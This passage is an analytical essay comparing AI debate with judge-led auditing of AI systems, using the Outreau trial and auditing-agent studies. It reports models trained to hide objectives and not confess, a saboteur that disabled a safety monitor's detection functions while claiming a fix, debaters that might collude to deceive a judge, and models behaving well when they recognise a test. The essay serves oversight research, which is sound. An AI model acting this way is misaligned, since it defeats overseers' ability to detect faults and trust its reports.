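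Even a correct proof assumes that humans answer the final, simple questions reliably. Carro and colleagues cite theoretical work by Voudouris and others, who argue that a dishonest debater could win by steering the debate towards questions that people tend to get wrong. In an abuse case, such a question might be whether a detailed and sincere account is likely to be true.

### Consultancy is not an investigation

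Michael and colleagues compare debate with adversarial trials and acknowledge the usual objections to such trials, including unequal lawyers and distorted evidence. They expect some of these problems to be easier to solve with AI, since the same model can argue both sides. They did not test an AI version of the inquisitorial magistrate because it would need an incentive to seek the truth, and providing that incentive is the problem debate is supposed to solve.

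Consultancy resembles a trial in which only one lawyer appears and a coin toss decides which side that lawyer represents. Unlike an investigating judge, the consultant has no duty to look for evidence on both sides. The experiments therefore show how much it can help to add an opposing advocate, but they do not compare party-led trials with judge-led ones.

The critic in Elasky and colleagues' debates comes closer to a neutral investigator, because it could agree with a solution as well as attack it. Some of the benefit they found may come from this independent check rather than the contest. Kenton and colleagues' experiment shows how easily training can remove such neutrality. They instructed one version of their critic to confirm correct solutions and object only to real flaws, but rewarded it only when the judge rejected the solution. Early in training, it often conceded that a solution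 was right. By the end it rarely did, and it behaved just like a critic told to attack from the start.

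## What would judge-led oversight of AI look like, and which lessons from the courts carry over?

An AI counterpart of the investigating judge would choose its own questions, gather evidence and reach a finding, with nobody assigned to argue for either answer. In a debate about a program that an AI system has written, the human judge hears about a faulty function only if the opposing system mentions it. A judge-led overseer would decide which functions to run and on which inputs, and could question the system that wrote the program about anything odd.

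In the simplest version of judge-led oversight, a person questions a single AI system. Its weakness, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out, is that the system's answers can steer the person's next questions. An overseer that can also run tests and read records depends less on those answers. Developers have begun to build such overseers, called auditing agents, which are AI systems that examine other AI systems for hidden faults.

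A judge in a debate decides whether a particular answer is right, while an auditing agent usually looks for a bad tendency that nobody has described to it. The success rates of the two methods therefore can't be compared directly.

### Auditing agents

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes how it trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams of researchers to investigate it without telling them what the objective was. Three teams found it, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) recount in *AuditBench*.

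People can do such an exercise only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an AI investigator that took the same test. It could talk to the model, search its training data and inspect its internals. It tended to fixate on an early hypothesis, the fault Fuller expected in judges who investigate. It did better when the researchers ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings.

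Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test of 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, and trained the models not to confess. Their investigator, the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

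Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless models. When asked to repair a crashing safety monitor, one saboteur made the monitor's detection functions return empty results and reported that it had fixed the problem. An auditing agent produced about 2,100 transcripts, and a researcher who did not know which models were saboteurs had two hours to study the results.

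| Exercise | Investigator | Hidden fault found | Harmless models accused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden objective | Human teams | 3 of 4 teams | None in the test |
| Hidden objective | One agent | 13% of runs | None in the test |
| Hidden objective | Many agents, findings pooled | 42% of attempts | None in the test |
| 56 models | Agent with chat only | 35.5% of runs | None in the test |
| 56 models | Agent with the best extra tool | 58.0% of runs | None in the test |
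| Sabotage | Agent and human | 3 of 3 (agent alone: 1 of 3) | 0 of 2 |

These results are weak evidence about false alarms, which matter most for a comparison with wrongful convictions. The investigator in the 56-model test had to make ten guesses whatever it found, so it would also have made ten about a harmless model. Only the sabotage exercise included harmless models, and it had just two, too few to estimate a false-alarm rate. An auditor who wrongly accused a third of all harmless models would still clear both of them 44% of the time. The researcher had some suspicions about the two harmless models, one of which had written a clearly false report, but put the chance of sabotage below 50% for each. The saboteurs also had no training in hiding what they did.

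A second Anthropic agent comes closer to measuring both kinds of error. It builds a test for a behaviour that researchers name in advance, and in 88% of runs the test distinguished between models with and without that behaviour. But knowing what to look for makes the task much easier. A third agent, which searched for unspecified problems, found seven of ten implanted behaviours, though a human had to review the many suspicious transcripts it produced. Anthropic has used auditing agents in its published assessments of Claude 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

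### Question sources separately

The French parliament's report on its Outreau inquiry, *Rapport fait au nom de la commission d'enquête* (Assemblée nationale, 2006), describes how accusers heard one another's answers. In 14 of the investigation's 17 confrontations, the investigating judge, Fabrice Burgaud, questioned accusers as a group. He would remind the main accuser, Myriam Badaoui, of her earlier statement and ask her to confirm it. After the suspect denied it, he questioned two other accusers who had just listened to her. In one hearing, Badaoui dated the abuse to 1998, "well before Christmas". The next accuser said it was before December 1998, and the third said only 1998.

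Burgaud then typically asked the suspect how three people held in different jails could agree without conferring. Defence lawyers repeatedly asked for separate confrontations, but Burgaud, his successor and the investigation chamber refused. Separate hearings would have meant almost fifty confrontations and might have kept the suspects in detention longer.

An AI overseer can easily question sources separately. Sheshadri and colleagues tested a related precaution, keeping investigators from seeing earlier findings. They gave some investigators summaries of conversations that another auditing tool, Petri, had already held with the model. Investigators with the summaries succeeded 30.9% of the time, compared with 35.5% for those without. They also questioned the model about a third as often, and half of them used their questions to pursue ideas from the summaries.

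The summaries did help investigators detect some faults. Investigators who had them detected a tendency to defer to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without them. But they detected a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, compared with 60 without them. It may therefore be best for an investigator to work alone before reading earlier findings. The experiment supports keeping one investigator's conclusions from another, but it did not test what happens when an AI witness hears another witness's answers.

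### Separate the investigator from the decider

At Outreau, Burgaud's successor was meant to decide for himself who should stand trial. But in his 93-page committal order, signed a week after the prosecutor's final submissions, he copied them almost word for word, including a typing error and a charge that a man had raped his son before the boy was born. The judge's main change was to send a woman to trial for rape although the prosecutor had asked to drop all the sexual charges against her.

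The presiding judge of the second Outreau trial told the inquiry that such copying happened in 95% of cases, so having two offices doesn't guarantee that they decide separately. The roles also have to be separated early enough, since Burgaud ruled on the defence's requests while he was still building the case.

Anthropic's sabotage exercise split the work between an agent, which gathered the evidence, and a human, who decided. The human did better than the agent alone, but may just have been a better reader. To isolate the effect of separation, researchers could give the same transcripts to the agent that gathered them and to a fresh copy, then compare their verdicts. None of these studies did this. The agents tend to fixate on early hypotheses, which is a good reason to expect separation to help, but for now this lesson rests mostly on an analogy with the courts.

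### Let a second party demand inquiries

The Outreau defence lawyers could ask for further expert reports, but Burgaud refused every request for a second psychological or psychiatric opinion, and the investigation chamber rejected every appeal it heard. When one suspect complained that her examination had taken place in poor conditions, Burgaud replied that the expert, whom he had chosen, was competent and had noticed no such problem. Some reports reached the defence almost a year after the experts filed them, when the investigation was nearly over.

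A law of March 2007 requires the investigating judge to send the parties' lawyers a copy of any decision ordering an expert report. They then have ten days to make requests about it, according to a ministerial answer published by the Assemblée nationale. This gives the defence an earlier say, but the defence still has to address its requests to the investigating judge.

For AI, a second system could name tests that the investigator must run unless an independent judge excuses it. This resembles Findley's proposal to combine neutral investigation with challenge by the parties. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tested part of this idea by having AI advisers work together to narrow their disagreement to simple points that a weaker judge could check. The judge's accuracy improved by 12.9% on average and by up to 27.5%. The advisers helped choose what the judge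 checked, but they could not compel anyone to gather new evidence.

Outside evaluators exist too. Anthropic and OpenAI have tested each other's public models, giving each company a critic with different tools and interests. But both companies agreed to the tests. The Outreau defence lacked the power to insist on a test against the investigator's wishes, and applying that power to AI oversight is still only an analogy.

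### Keep failed lines of inquiry in the record

In January 2002, one of the Outreau suspects, Daniel Legrand the younger, wrote to Burgaud that he had seen the murder of a Belgian girl. Burgaud read the letter to Badaoui, who confirmed the story. The police found no body and no report of a missing girl. Six weeks later, Legrand admitted that he had invented the murder, partly to expose Badaoui as a liar. Belgian police noted that Badaoui said yes to whatever anyone put to her.

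The false lead was therefore some of the best evidence about the main accuser's reliability. But in April, Burgaud split the murder inquiry from the main case, and the defence lost access to that part of the file. When lawyers raised the lead at the first trial, they were told it was still under investigation.

AI models can also confirm things that are not true. One of Sheshadri and colleagues' tools alters a model's internal activity to make it more honest, but the altered models often confessed to faults they did not have. The investigators then followed false leads, and their success rate fell to 22.3%. A later reviewer who saw only the one confession that turned out to be right would find it far more convincing than they should. An overseer could use Legrand's check by suggesting an invented fault and recording whether the model admits to it.

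None of these exercises tested whether a reviewer who can see the failed leads makes better decisions, so the lesson depends on the legal case. Keeping the records would be easy, since software can save every question and answer, but someone would still have to find the important ones among thousands of transcripts.

### Make reviewers examine the evidence afresh

The investigation chamber upheld 60 of 67 rulings on the detention of seven Outreau suspects. Not all 60 were mistakes, because one of the seven, Badaoui, had abused children. But some of the judges' explanations are worrying. One asked why she should go further if she had read a colleague's reasoning and the evidence it cited, and agreed. The chamber's president estimated that it dealt with about 25 cases at each hearing, which left little time to examine each one afresh.

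Review by different judges could change the result. In April 2002, the investigation chamber kept a suspect in jail without checking whether her brother could take her in. Four months later, a differently composed panel released her on condition that she live with him. In December 2006, the justice minister presented reforms that included real review by the chamber and video recordings of interviews by the investigating judge, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu intégral* (2006).

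This lesson has the best support from work on AI. In the sabotage exercise, the agent's overall report and average scores revealed only one saboteur. The agent's summaries of individual transcripts almost always described the sabotage correctly, but it lost that information when it condensed thousands of them into one report. The human caught the other two saboteurs by reading the most suspicious transcripts. Treutlein and colleagues concluded that the audit still needs a person to do this.

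*DeepFact* (2026) tested having one AI agent review another's fact-checking. Each agent checked factual claims, compared its verdicts with another agent's, and then gave a new decision. These decisions were more accurate than the other agent's original verdicts, even when the reviewer was the weaker of the two. But weaker and stronger reviewers gained about equally, which suggests that they were limited more by the available evidence than by their skill in judging it. A French appeal panel that rereads a file without ordering new inquiries is also limited by the evidence already in the file.

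An AI reviewer can also start without the first investigator's assumptions, unlike a human judge, who can't forget a colleague's ruling. *DiscoveryAgent*, a system for scientific research, has auditors that check claims in a report against the underlying research files. In the evaluation that *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes, each run begins in a fresh environment with no memory of earlier work.

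### Copies that make the same mistakes

Two judges who read the same file can at least bring different experience to it, but two copies of one model share their training. Even models from different companies make similar mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The correlation among human forecasters is usually 0.1 to 0.3.

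If *n* forecasters have equally large errors with correlation *r*, averaging their answers helps as much as averaging those of *n*/[1 + (*n* − 1)*r*] independent forecasters. Three models whose errors have a correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent models, while three people whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to about 2.1 independent people. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between accurate models and between models from the same developer, so better models may not reduce the overlap.

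A panel of AI investigators is weaker if its members are copies of the same model, because they may share a blind spot and agree on a false account. Debate has a modest advantage because it assigns one copy to attack an answer that both would otherwise accept, but a copy with the same blind spot may attack the wrong point. Evidence from outside the models, such as the result of running a program, helps more than another opinion, and an investigator is well placed to collect it.

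### Training the participants

A legal system can reward lawyers for winning, but it can't train them through thousands of practice trials in which only the winning habits survive, as developers can with AI debaters. The debaters' reward depends only on the judge's verdict, so developers can keep training them on questions nobody knows the answer to. Rewarding an investigator for accuracy requires cases with known answers, such as models with implanted faults, and the investigator may learn to find only faults of that kind. This favours debate when reliable answers are scarce, as long as the judge's verdicts are good enough to train on.

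Training also creates a danger of collusion, which courts guard against by giving opposing parties separate lawyers. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) warns that advanced debaters might work together to deceive the judge. An investigator that gathers its own evidence could catch some of the lies they agree on, which is a reason to include one in debate.

### Asking again from the same starting point

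An overseer can restart an AI model from exactly the same state and ask the question differently, whereas a court cannot undo the effect of suggestive questions on a child.

In an invented example, an overseer asks 100 fresh copies of a model whether they tampered with a test, and five say they did. The overseer then tells another 100 fresh copies that it already knows they tampered, and 70 say they did. The wording of the question caused most of the confessions in the second group. The courts in the Outreau and Kern County cases could not have run this check on a witness.

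Repetition strongly favours investigation, because the investigator controls the questions and can vary one thing at a time. Repeating a debate mainly shows how much the verdict depends on chance or on who speaks first. Repetition has limits in both cases. Pooling many of Anthropic's agents achieved about as much as four independent attempts would if someone always recognised a correct answer. With a 13% success rate, four such attempts would include at least one success 43% of the time. A model may also tell the same lie every time, or behave well because it recognises the test, a possibility that Treutlein and colleagues left for future work.

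### Judging a system that knows more

A judge who knows less about medicine than an expert witness can usually find another expert, but an advanced AI system may understand its own work better than any available person. This is a serious problem for an investigator who relies on questions, because it is hard to ask about a flaw one cannot imagine. *Confirmation bias* notes that judges also tend to agree more with stronger AI advisers.

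Debate has the advantage here, since an equally capable opponent can tell the judge where to look. In the experiment with a hidden fact, the contest also did better when the opposing party had a clue to the fact. But that advantage also shrinks as the gap in ability grows. Elasky and colleagues cite a comparison of four oversight games. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap, but success rates fell in all four games as the overseen system became stronger. The other games involved different tasks, including finding hidden flaws in code, so the ranking is only rough.

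Unlike courts, investigators can examine an AI system's internal workings and training data as well as its statements, which may help. Anthropic found tools for doing this essential to uncovering the hidden objective in its first exercise. In the 56-model test, they helped with some models but made investigators slightly less successful with those most thoroughly trained not to confess. The most useful tools in that test used another AI model to write many varied prompts for the suspect model.
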